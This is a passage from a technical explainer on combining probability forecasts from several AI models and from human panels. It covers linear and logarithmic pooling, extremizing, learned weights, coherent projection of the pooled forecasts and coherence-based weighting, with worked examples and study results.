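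The logarithmic pool also gives small probabilities more influence than the linear pool does. If a well-informed weather model gives a hurricane 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives it 20%, the linear pool gives about 10% and the logarithmic pool about 1.6%. Neyman and Roughgarden favour the lower figure because a calibrated model must have good evidence to give such a low probability. However, an overconfident model could pull the logarithmic pool down in the same way, and a forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled forecast zero unless another forecast is exactly 1. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives the actual outcome zero probability gets a score of minus infinity (Neyman 2024, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*).

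The argument for extremizing is that the models' forecasts may rest on different evidence. Suppose the probability of A starts at 0.50 and each of two models receives one clue that raises it to 0.70. If both received the same clue, the right pooled forecast is 0.70. If the clues were independent, it is 0.84, which corresponds to d = 2. The right factor therefore depends on how much information the models share, which cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

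The median resists outliers, which helps most in large, uneven crowds. Alur and colleagues report that, in a public survey averaging 49 responses per question, the median scored better than the mean, 0.145 against 0.159. For superforecasters, with about eight responses per question, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112.

### How shared errors limit the average

If n models have equally large errors with no common bias, and every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured between three older models implies a factor of 0.85 for three models, and adding more similar models could not bring it below 0.77. With a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range Spiro gives for human forecasters, the factor for three forecasters would be 0.47. Part of the correlation comes from the shared outcomes,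 so these factors describe the gain from averaging, not how similar the models' reasoning is.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the models share. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the human community on Metaculus.

A less accurate model can therefore improve a panel more than a better one whose errors resemble those of models already on it. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 questions by trying all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best team combined two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained for forecasting with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy by itself, but leaving it out lowered the team's Metaculus baseline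 score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could replace the other. These figures have no confidence intervals, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

Discussion between models seems to follow the same pattern. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

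### Weights learned from resolved questions

An overseer with a record of past forecasts can use it to fit the weights. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, with a bounded scoring rule and its matching pool, a simple procedure that adjusts the weights after each outcome eventually does almost as well as the best fixed weights. Researchers often drop the requirements that weights be positive and sum to 1, and the pool is then no longer guaranteed to be coherent.

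Douven compared fixed and learned rules on 94 questions that resolved after the training data of all 15 models ended. The models had no search tool, so they relied on their training.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The mean did worse than no forecast at all and was no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones. The fixed rules most likely ranked as they did because the models were confident without being informed. The mean of conflicting confident answers is usually closer to 0.5 than their median is, and on these questions 0.5 was a better answer than almost any the models gave. The logarithmic pool, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, did worse than the median.

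The logistic regression learned a weight for each model and converted the weighted sum into a probability. It beat every model and every fixed rule, but its margin over a constant 0.5 was only 0.009. It was more accurate than the mean on 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage over the mean came from large gains on a few questions. The neural network was more accurate than the mean on 62. Douven trained both on 160 earlier questions. Some models may have seen the outcomes of those questions in training, which probably made the weights less suitable for the new questions.

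The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.482 with how independent its errors were, and of −0.075 with its accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can help when two models share a bias, because subtracting one forecast from the other cancels it. With only 15 models, though, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that accuracy mattered little is also limited, because no model was accurate on these questions.

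Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243 on the same 94 questions, nearly as well as the regression on all 15 models. The formula can only give answers between 0.27 and 0.73, so much of its success must come from avoiding extreme forecasts. It would also be badly incoherent on related questions. If both models gave three exclusive outcomes one third each, the formula would give each of them 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

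Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested learned weights on a much larger scale, with 70 models and questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds questions about future events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. They then tested whether two weaker models together could match the strongest in their group, fitting a non-negative coefficient for each model on half the questions and testing the result on the other half.

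| Rule | Groups where some pair matched the strongest model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Mean of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

The first column makes every rule look better than it is, because the largest group has 136 pairs and the best of them may have come first by luck. The second column is a better guide, and the learned linear pool is clearly ahead there. Adding models helped little: the learned linear pool succeeded in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five.

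The coefficients suggest that much of the gain came from lowering every forecast, which helps if the models overestimate the chance of yes, as Spiro's did. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the best pair's coefficients summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, they were 0.53 and 0.13, so the pool would give at most 0.66 even if both models were certain of yes. A log-odds pool without a constant term cannot lower every forecast, because it treats yes and no symmetrically. This probably explains why, in one group of older models, 27 of 28 pairs matched the strongest model with linear pooling and only 2 did with log-odds pooling.

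The feature that improves accuracy here also makes the pooled forecasts incoherent. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both gave A and "not A" a probability of 0.5, the pool would give each statement 0.33, so the two would sum to 0.66 instead of 1. The problem seems smaller for newer models, since the coefficients for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Mini were 0.44 and 0.59, which sum to 1.03.

Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibrating single models would explain the result. They fitted a correction to each weaker model. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 of 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2. Combining therefore adds something beyond recalibration, but they did not correct the strongest model in the same way, so the comparison is still biased in favour of the pairs.

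Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, asked what a language model adds when the overseer already has a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They moved the existing forecast g some way towards the model's forecast f, to g + λ(f − g). If y is the outcome, the best value of λ is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E denotes the average over questions. Disagreement therefore helps only if it tends to point towards or away from the truth. If the model's disagreement has no relation to the existing forecast's errors, the best λ is zero, however large the disagreement.

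On 4,974 resolved questions, the best of four open models had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated existing forecast, but a learned combination was 3.35% better than that forecast (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Because the weights in this combination sum to 1, its forecasts for A and "not A" agree before recalibration. The weights may be negative, though, and a negative weight can make other sets of forecasts incoherent. Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved what they added to it. An overseer should therefore collect the models' forecasts before showing them anyone else's.

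### Reconciling and recalibrating

The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, combines ten independent runs, each with its own news search. Alur and colleagues compared ways of combining these runs on 498 questions from ForecastBench. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a randomly chosen run 0.1182.

Asking a language model to combine the forecasts made the results worse. A supervisor that read all the forecasts and reasoned to a new one scored 0.1168, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Their reasoning showed that the supervisors gave outlying forecasts too much weight. Alur and colleagues then changed the supervisor's task to finding the points on which the runs disagreed and searching for facts that would settle them. Its forecast replaced the mean only when the supervisor had high confidence in the change, and this version scored 0.1125.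 The new evidence probably accounts for most of the difference.

A final recalibration gained about four times as much. Multiplying the log-odds of the mean by √3 improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 because the runs had been too cautious, often giving about 0.6 when 0.85 would have been right. The same step would have hurt Douven's panel, whose mean was already overconfident. An overseer therefore needs resolved questions to check whether a panel is too cautious or overconfident before extremizing its mean.

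Extremizing need not make an incoherent panel worse. Zhu and Griffiths traced part of the incoherence in models' answers to a pull towards 0.5, which extremizing counteracts. But a fixed factor can overcorrect. A model that moves every answer a fifth of the way towards 0.5 gives four equally likely atoms 0.30 each. Extremizing by a factor of √3 turns each 0.30 into 0.19, and the total falls from 1.2 to 0.75.

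## Moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set

Projection would correct those four forecasts without overshooting. The four probabilities must sum to 1, and the smallest change that achieves this lowers each from 0.30 to 0.25. The overseer can calculate this from the forecasts and the logical relations between the events, without any resolved questions.

The coherent approximation principle (CAP), from *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, applies this idea to a whole panel at once. Predd and colleagues write it as an optimisation. If model i gave event j the forecast p̂ᵢⱼ, the overseer looks for one probability pⱼ per event that minimises

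Σᵢ Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ᵢⱼ)²

on the condition that the pⱼ are coherent. The sum runs only over forecasts that the models gave.

### The solution for the three-model panel

The panel's three models gave eight forecasts, so the sum has eight terms, but there is a shortcut. The summed squared distance from a number p to N forecasts equals N times the squared distance from p to their average, plus a constant that does not depend on p. The overseer can therefore work with the averages, each weighted by the number of answers behind it:

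3(a − 0.70)² + 2(b − 0.30)² + 3(c − 0.40)².

The averages would make this distance zero, but they break the rule c ≤ b. The smallest change that satisfies the rule sets both b and c to their weighted mean, (2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.40)/5 = 0.36. The forecast for A does not change because the new numbers satisfy every inequality that involves it.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
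| Answers behind it | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| CAP | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If every model is coherent and answers every question, CAP gives the same forecasts as the linear pool, because the averages are already coherent and no other forecasts would make the sum smaller.

Equal forecasts for B and "A and B" imply that B without A has probability zero. Model 1, the only model with a complete and coherent set, gave that outcome 0.10. The zero results from projection, because the point in a region nearest to a point outside it lies on the region's surface, where in this case at least one atom has probability zero. An overseer who cares about B happening without A should ask the models about it directly and add their answers to the sum.

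Model 3 influences the forecast for B although it never gave one. Without Model 3, CAP would put B at 0.3125, and Model 3's high forecast for "A and B" raises that to 0.36. But Model 3's other answers imply a probability of at least 0.55 for B, and if it had stated any number consistent with them, the panel's forecast for B would have been between 0.39 and 0.45. A model that skips a question therefore loses some influence on it, even when its other answers limit what its forecast could be. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, considers four proposals for pooling the opinions of people who judge different events and argues that none of them works.

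Predd and colleagues also give CAP a statistical interpretation. If each forecast is a coherent true value plus independent random noise of the same size, CAP finds the coherent set that makes the observed forecasts most likely. This assumption fits AI models poorly, because their errors are correlated and partly systematic. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities for four atoms are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and it moves each a fifth of the way towards 0.5, as in Zhu and Griffiths's account. Its forecasts are then 0.66, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. Projection turns these into 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, which are coherent but still too cautious.

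### Why the total score falls whatever happens

A stronger argument for projection needs no assumption about noise. Let r be the panel's average forecasts, r* their projection onto the coherent set, and y the actual outcome, which is the corner of that set with 1 for each event that happened and 0 for each that didn't. The total Brier score of a group of forecasts is its squared distance from y, with each event weighted by the number of answers it received.

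Draw one line from r* to r and another from r* to any coherent point. The angle between them is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from r* towards that coherent point would stay inside the convex region and come closer to r, so r* would not be the nearest point after all. Because the outcome y is itself a coherent point, Pythagoras's theorem then gives

|r − y|² ≥ |r* − y|² + |r − r*|².

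The last term is the squared distance the forecasts moved. For the panel it is 2 × 0.06² + 3 × 0.04² = 0.012, so CAP's total Brier score over the eight forecasts must be at least 0.012 lower than that of the averages.

| Outcome | Total for the averages | Total for CAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.330 | 2.318 | 0.012 |
| Only A | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.012 |
| Only B | 2.930 | 2.678 | 0.252 |
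| Neither | 2.130 | 2.118 | 0.012 |

In three of the four outcomes, B and "A and B" resolve the same way. The corners for these outcomes lie on the same flat face as CAP's forecast, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the reduction is 0.012. If only B happens, the reduction is much larger because the averages gave "A and B" a higher probability than B.

Compared with the models' original eight forecasts, CAP lowers the total by at least 0.087, but averaging alone accounts for 0.075 of that. Coherence accounts for the other 0.012, or 0.0015 per forecast. This part is small because it grows with the square of the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar measured an average arbitrage profit of 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B. A set of 14 forecasts with that profit has a coherent set within 0.002 of every forecast, so the guaranteed reduction over all 14 is at most 14 × 0.002², which is less than 0.0001.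 Projection may help such a model more, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee covers the total score, not the score on each question. If A and B both happen, CAP's forecast of 0.36 for "A and B" is worse than the average of 0.40, and its Brier score rises from 0.360 to 0.410. The score for B improves by more, from 0.490 to 0.410. A single model's forecasts can also score better than the panel's forecasts that replace them. In that case, Model 3's two forecasts would have scored 0.24 in total, against 0.50 for the panel's.

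*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no method that works without the outcomes can guarantee a better score on one chosen question, because the Brier score is proper. The true probability of "A and B" might be exactly the forecast 0.40, and then any change to that forecast worsens its expected score. In that case B's probability must be at least 0.40 too, so the forecast of 0.30 for B was wrong. Correcting it improves the expected score on B by more than the score on "A and B" worsens, but an overseer whose decision depends only on "A and B" does not benefit from that improvement.

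The distance also has to weight the events as the final score does. CAP counts B twice and "A and B" three times, because two models answered the first and three answered the second. Suppose the overseer publishes one forecast per event and scores each event once. If neither event happens, the averages score 0.250 on B and "A and B" together, and CAP's forecasts score 0.259, which is worse. Projecting with equal weights gives 0.35 for both events and a score of 0.245. The number of models that answered a question is a reasonable measure of how much evidence the overseer has about it, but the guarantee holds only for a score that uses the same weights.

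Finally, the events must resolve according to the logic the overseer assumed. Suppose the question about B resolves on the government's first estimate of economic growth, and the question about "A and B" resolves on a later revision. If the first estimate shows a small contraction and the revision a small expansion, "A and B" can resolve yes while B resolves no. That outcome is not a corner of the coherent region, and CAP's total would be 0.228 worse than that of the averages, 19 times the guaranteed gain.

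*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that projection can increase the expected error when some resolutions break the assumed relations. A small fraction of its test questions about "A or B" resolved that way. Projected forecasts scored 0.0027 worse on the "A or B" questions, which could be chance, and better on every other kind. An overseer should compare the resolution rules of linked questions before projecting, because questions that look logically related may have different deadlines or data sources.

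### Other scores need other distances

Minimizing squared distance suits the Brier score but can badly worsen forecasts under another score. For example, if three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, have forecasts of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10, the nearest coherent set by squared distance is 0.50, 0.50 and 0. If the third outcome happens, the total Brier score improves from 1.53 to 1.50, but the logarithmic score drops to minus infinity because that outcome's forecast is now zero.

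Each proper scoring rule has its own distance, called a Bregman divergence. It starts from a convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards. The divergence from x to y is the gap at x between the graph of φ and its tangent at y:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y).

With φ(x) = x², D(x, y) is the squared distance (x − y)². With φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), it is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which Hess and Levine use as a measure of incoherence. In both cases, D(x, y) is the amount that reporting y while believing x adds to the expected penalty. For the Brier score, this is the term (r − 0.70)², which penalizes a model that believes 0.70 for exaggerating.

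The geometric argument also works for other proper scores. Under any of them, every incoherent forecast has a coherent replacement with a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and no coherent forecast has such a replacement. De Finetti proved this for the quadratic score, Lindley extended it to a broad class of scores in 1982, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives a general account in terms of Bregman divergences. An overseer can therefore improve Model 2's forecasts without knowing anything about the events, but cannot do the same for Model 1's. Most Bregman divergences are asymmetric, so the overseer must minimise the divergence from the coherent set to the forecasts, not the reverse, to guarantee this improvement.

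Under the logarithmic score, projection moves all three log-odds in the example by the same amount, which gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The third outcome keeps a positive probability, and the total logarithmic score improves whichever outcome happens.

For a panel, the choice of distance also determines how the forecasts are pooled. The mean of the models' forecasts minimizes the summed squared distance to them, and the number whose log-odds are the average of theirs minimizes the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence. So CAP for the Brier score starts from the linear pool, and CAP for the logarithmic score starts from the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden derived the same pairs by a different route. The logarithmic version gives the panel 0.71 for A and 0.35 for both B and "A and B". These differ little from 0.70 and 0.36 because no forecast is close to 0 or 1.

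*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) applies the same geometry to a model that answers a question and its paraphrase differently. It proves that projection brings the model closer to an ideal coherent one under the divergence the designer chose. It also finds that improving under a whole family of divergences at once is possible only under very restrictive conditions, so an overseer has to choose the score before choosing the repair.

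### Repairing many events in small groups

Solving CAP exactly takes quadratic programming with one unknown for each atom. This is at least as hard as checking coherence, because a set of forecasts is coherent exactly when CAP leaves it unchanged. In general, an exact solution therefore becomes impractical for dozens of basic events.

Predd and colleagues get around the difficulty by requiring coherence only within small groups of at most three events, such as an event and its opposite, or A, B and "A and B". The method replaces one group's forecasts with the nearest coherent set and leaves all other forecasts unchanged. It then does the same for the next group, using the updated forecasts, and returns to the first group after the last. Linear averaging is the extreme case in which every event forms its own group, and exact CAP is the case in which one group contains every event.

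The guarantee on the total Brier score still holds when forecasts are made coherent one group at a time. The set of forecasts that are coherent within one group is larger than the set that are coherent everywhere, but it is still convex and contains every possible outcome, so the Pythagorean argument applies at each step. The overseer can therefore stop after any step with a total no worse than the one before, whichever outcome occurs.

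An overseer who makes only small groups of forecasts coherent can still end up with an incoherent set. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.50, and the conjunctions "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" each have probability zero. The forecasts for any two events and their conjunction are coherent. But if no two events can happen together, their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, and these sum to 1.50. A bettor who sells the forecaster bets on all three events at 0.50 each, and gets bets on the conjunctions for free, makes at least 0.50.

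The method may also stop somewhere other than the nearest point. Suppose the panel's averages also include an event C at 0.60 and a forecast of 0.44 for "B and C", with each event counted once. B is then at 0.30, below both "A and B" at 0.40 and "B and C" at 0.44.

| | B | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with A first | 0.395 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| Group with C first | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
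| Nearest coherent set | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

Both results are coherent and beat the original forecasts in every outcome, but they depend on which group came first. Kotawala uses a refinement by Boyle and Dykstra that removes this dependence. Each time the method returns to a group, it first undoes the correction it made there in the previous round. The forecasts converge to the nearest set that is coherent for all the groups.

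The simpler version seems to lose little accuracy. Predd and colleagues ran it on five collections of human forecasts, and it converged within ten passes on each. The largest collection contained 1,598 forecasts by 47 business students about ten stocks. Combining them took about ten seconds on a computer of the time, while the earlier method, which searched by random trial, took several hours. When they used the simpler version to repair each student's forecasts separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for the exact solution.

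### Repairing before or after pooling

The overseer could also project each model's forecasts first and then average the results. For Models 1 and 2 alone, the two orders give different forecasts.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, then project | 0.65 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Project, then pool | 0.65 | 0.3375 | 0.2875 |

Model 1 gives B a probability 0.10 higher than "A and B", which is coherent, while Model 2 gives B a probability 0.15 lower, which is not. If the overseer averages the forecasts first, the gaps partly cancel, leaving B 0.025 below "A and B", and projection then makes the two probabilities equal. If the overseer projects first, Model 2's gap becomes zero and Model 1's stays at 0.10, so the average puts B 0.05 above "A and B".

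When every model answers every question, CAP gives the same result as pooling first, and only pooling first is guaranteed to score no worse than the plain average. Projecting first can do worse. Its total Brier score for B and "A and B" is about 0.001 higher than that of the unrepaired averages if both events happen, neither happens or only A happens. If only B happens, its score is 0.074 lower than theirs, because it gives that outcome a probability of 0.05, while pooling first gives it zero.

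Whether to pool or project first depends on what caused the contradiction. If Model 2's answers vary randomly around a coherent estimate, pooling first lets the errors cancel before the repair. Projecting first corrects only the answers that break the rule and leaves those that err in the permitted direction, so the average gap between the probabilities of B and "A and B" is too wide. If Model 2 has misunderstood one of the questions, there is more reason to repair its forecasts before pooling, so that its mistake does not offset Model 1's probability of B happening without A.

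For an event and its opposite, projecting each model's forecasts and then averaging gives the same result under the squared distance as averaging first, because projection simply adds half of the shortfall to each forecast. With three or more exclusive outcomes, the two orders can give different results, because projection may set a probability to zero for some models and not for others. Dividing each model's probabilities by their sum and then taking a rescaled geometric mean across models avoids this problem, since the divisors cancel.

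Missing forecasts create a further difficulty for an overseer who projects each model's forecasts before averaging, because the averages can still be incoherent. Separate repairs leave Model 1's and Model 3's numbers unchanged and give Model 2 a forecast of 0.275 for both B and "A and B". The available forecasts then average 0.3375 for B and 0.375 for "A and B", which is incoherent. A second projection brings both to 0.36. This matches CAP here because Model 2's repair did not change the sum of its two forecasts, but in general the two methods can give different results.

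### Specialists that never see the whole question

Some AI systems have this problem by design. To make fewer calls, a planning model sends each part of a question to a different specialist model and assembles the answers. Each forecast then comes from one model, as though every other member of a panel had declined to answer. Kotawala describes a system of this kind that split a question about the largest US stock market listing by an AI startup in 2026 into four exclusive categories: infrastructure, model labs, applications and other. Four specialists each judged one category without seeing the rest, and their probabilities summed to 2.50. Subtracting 0.375 from each forecast gives the nearest coherent set, provided that none falls below zero.

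Kotawala proves that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical relation connects the parts. For example, an overseer who took a forecast of 0.40 for B from Model 1 and 0.55 for "A and B" from Model 3 would have an incoherent set, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than B. Asking every model every question and averaging the coherent answers would avoid the problem but would multiply the number of calls by the number of models.

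To measure how often this happens, Kotawala took groups of logically related questions, made each of four models' forecasts coherent within each group, and then assigned each question to one model at random. Any incoherence in the assembled set therefore came from combining the models. It appeared in 94% of the sets of exclusive outcomes, 66% of the pairs of opposites, 43% of the "or" groups and 33% of the "and" groups, 1,876 cases in all. With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the sets of exclusive outcomes were still incoherent, although the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. When the specialists were four separate runs of the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the distance from coherence was still between 22% and 60% of that for four different models.

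Kotawala also tried to fix the forecasts with language models. Giving specialists web search results did not help. A model that read all the forecasts and reconciled them cut the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028, but it made 7 of 100 sets worse. A reasoning model that could question the specialists repeatedly left no incoherence in 200 trials, using about 6.7 calls per question. Projection did the same in about a millisecond with no extra calls. However, projection had an advantage in this comparison because Kotawala gave it the logical relations explicitly, while the language models had to infer them from text. An overseer who collects forecasts from free-form conversations would first have to work out which questions are related, and projection cannot enforce a relation that the overseer misses.

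## Whether enforcing coherence makes a panel more accurate

If events resolve according to the logic the overseer assumed, projection always lowers the panel's total Brier score, but the guaranteed gain may be tiny. The gain in practice depends on how badly real forecasters contradict themselves. An overseer might also give less weight to a model that contradicts itself, suspecting that it forecasts less accurately than one that doesn't. No theorem supports that suspicion, so it needs separate evidence.

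### Five panels of people

Predd and colleagues tested CAP on forecasts from five groups. Business students at Rice University forecast how stocks would perform in the third quarter of 2000, and other Rice students forecast economic indicators for late 2001. Two groups of basketball enthusiasts each forecast a Houston Rockets game, and a group of Houston homeowners forecast local property prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 complex ones, such as "p and q" or "p or not q".

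Predd and colleagues scored a pooled forecast by replacing the forecast of each person who had judged that event with the pooled one, then averaging the Brier scores.

| Panel | Original forecasts | Linear pool | Each person corrected | CAP for the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (47 people) | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.273 | 0.245 |
| Economy (31) | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game (29) | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.188 |
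| Basketball, second game (36) | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| Homeowners (17) | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.220 |

CAP scored best on every panel. For an overseer who would otherwise average the forecasts, the relevant comparison is with the linear pool. CAP's gain over the linear pool was 0.041 for stocks and only 0.005 to 0.015 on the other four panels, where averaging alone produced most of the improvement.

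The stock panel probably differed because its forecasts were spread over so many events. Its 30 basic events can form 2,610 complex events of the kinds used, but the students made only 1,128 forecasts of complex events. If the events were drawn evenly, about two thirds of those forecasts had no second forecast to average with. CAP could still improve them, because about 16 students had judged each basic event and the laws of probability link the basic events to the complex ones. The other panels had 10 basic events and at most 270 complex ones, so there were more forecasts of each event to average.

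Much of the gain also required no knowledge of stocks or basketball. If the question forms were equally common, a forecaster who gave every basic event 0.5, every "and" 0.25 and every "or" 0.75 would score about 0.21 whatever happened. CAP did worse than that on the stock and homeowner panels, and only slightly better on the other three. It seems mainly to have removed errors that anyone who knew the laws of probability would have avoided.

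Predd and colleagues also measured slope, which is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. A higher slope is better.

| Panel | Original forecasts | Each person corrected | CAP for the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| Economy | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.153 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.140 | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Basketball, second game | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.150 |
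| Homeowners | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.202 |

Here CAP beat individual correction only on the stock panel, and on the economy panel it did no better than the original forecasts. Osherson and Vardi had earlier found that CAP did better on slope as well.

Replacing each forecast for an event with the average leaves their sum, and therefore the slope, unchanged. So correcting each person's forecasts and then averaging them would give the slopes in the middle column, which is some evidence for correcting before averaging. But slope, like an unsquared penalty, rewards claiming certainty, so it favours methods that leave forecasts more extreme.

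Predd and colleagues (2008) describe the method as giving "competitive forecasting gains" compared with rival methods, a modest claim that fits these figures.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Coherence weighting uses a forecaster's contradictions to decide how much that forecaster should count. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measure incoherence as the distance between a forecaster's probabilities p and the nearest coherent set y:

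ι = √ Σ (p − y)².

They then take a weighted average of the corrected forecasts. One formula for the weight is

w = e^(−βι),

where the overseer chooses β. If β is zero, everyone counts equally, and a higher β penalises incoherence more.

In the three-model panel, Models 1 and 3 are coherent, so each has a weight of 1. The nearest coherent set to Model 2's forecasts differs from them by 0.075 on two forecasts, so Model 2's ι is √(2 × 0.075²), or about 0.106.

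| β | Model 2's weight | A | B | A and B | B and "A and B" after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The weighted averages are still incoherent because Model 3 gave no forecast for B, so the overseer has to project them again. At β = 100, Model 2 has no influence.

Model 3 gets full weight partly because it gave no forecast for B. Its two forecasts, for A and for "A and B", could contradict each other only if it rated "A and B" more likely than A. A model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to be incoherent, so an overseer should compare models only on questions they all answered.

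Other researchers have used different weighting formulas. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) weights each forecaster in proportion to how much more coherent they are than the least coherent member, who gets zero weight. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan and colleagues, 2019) ranks the forecasters from most to least coherent and weights each by one divided by their rank.

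The largest test used nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tried weights based on incoherence and weights based on distance from the group's consensus. They report that the weighted versions of CAP were significantly more accurate than the unweighted version, but with so many estimates, even a small gain could be statistically significant.

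Karvetski and colleagues asked 58 undergraduates about 60 general-knowledge topics, with four statements on each. For example, the students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Correcting and weighting the answers improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

Students who had no idea often answered 0.5 to both "Armstrong" and "not Armstrong", which is coherent. Karvetski and colleagues got the best results by ignoring that pair and checking only whether the probabilities for "Armstrong" and "Aldrin" summed to the probability for "Armstrong or Aldrin". Answering 0.5 to all three fails this check. The nearest coherent set is 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so ι is 0.29, and at β = 10 the weight is only 0.06.

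Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to find out how much the weighting itself contributed. They corrected everyone's answers first, then compared weighted with unweighted averages in simulated groups of up to 100 people. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4%.

That figure probably overstates what an overseer could expect. It comes from the best of many combinations of formula, β and group size, and the simulated groups drew repeatedly on only 28 or 30 people. Absolute error also rewards certainty, as shown earlier for unsquared penalties. Collins and colleagues note that strong weighting often settled on answers that were both coherent and certain, so part of the gain resembles the gain from extremizing. The original study used the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw, but its 30% figure includes the gain from correcting the answers.

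### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon will assign a probability of 1 to "Armstrong", 0 to "Aldrin" and 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are coherent even if the person has never thought about the laws of probability. Someone who is guessing has to remember earlier answers to stay coherent. Coherence can therefore be a sign of knowledge, which Collins and colleagues call the diagnostic route from coherence to accuracy.

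If that explanation is right, coherence should be a better sign of knowledge when it is harder to fake, and it was. Weighting by coherence helped more for the 30 students who saw the statements about each topic separated by questions on every other topic than for the 28 who saw them one after another. Students who saw the statements together could make their numbers add up without knowing the answer.

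The same explanation implies that coherence on one topic is weak evidence of knowledge about another. Collins and colleagues tested weighting each student by coherence on the other 59 topics. The gains were small and inconsistent when the statements were far apart, and almost nonexistent when they were together.

Coherence can also lead directly to accuracy when the task is mainly a calculation. Collins and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people were given some of the probabilities linking two turtle species to their genes and had to work out the rest. Bayes' theorem gives answers that are both coherent and correct, and coherence weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 38.0%. Coherence on one set of answers also helped to predict accuracy on another, because the same skill produced both.

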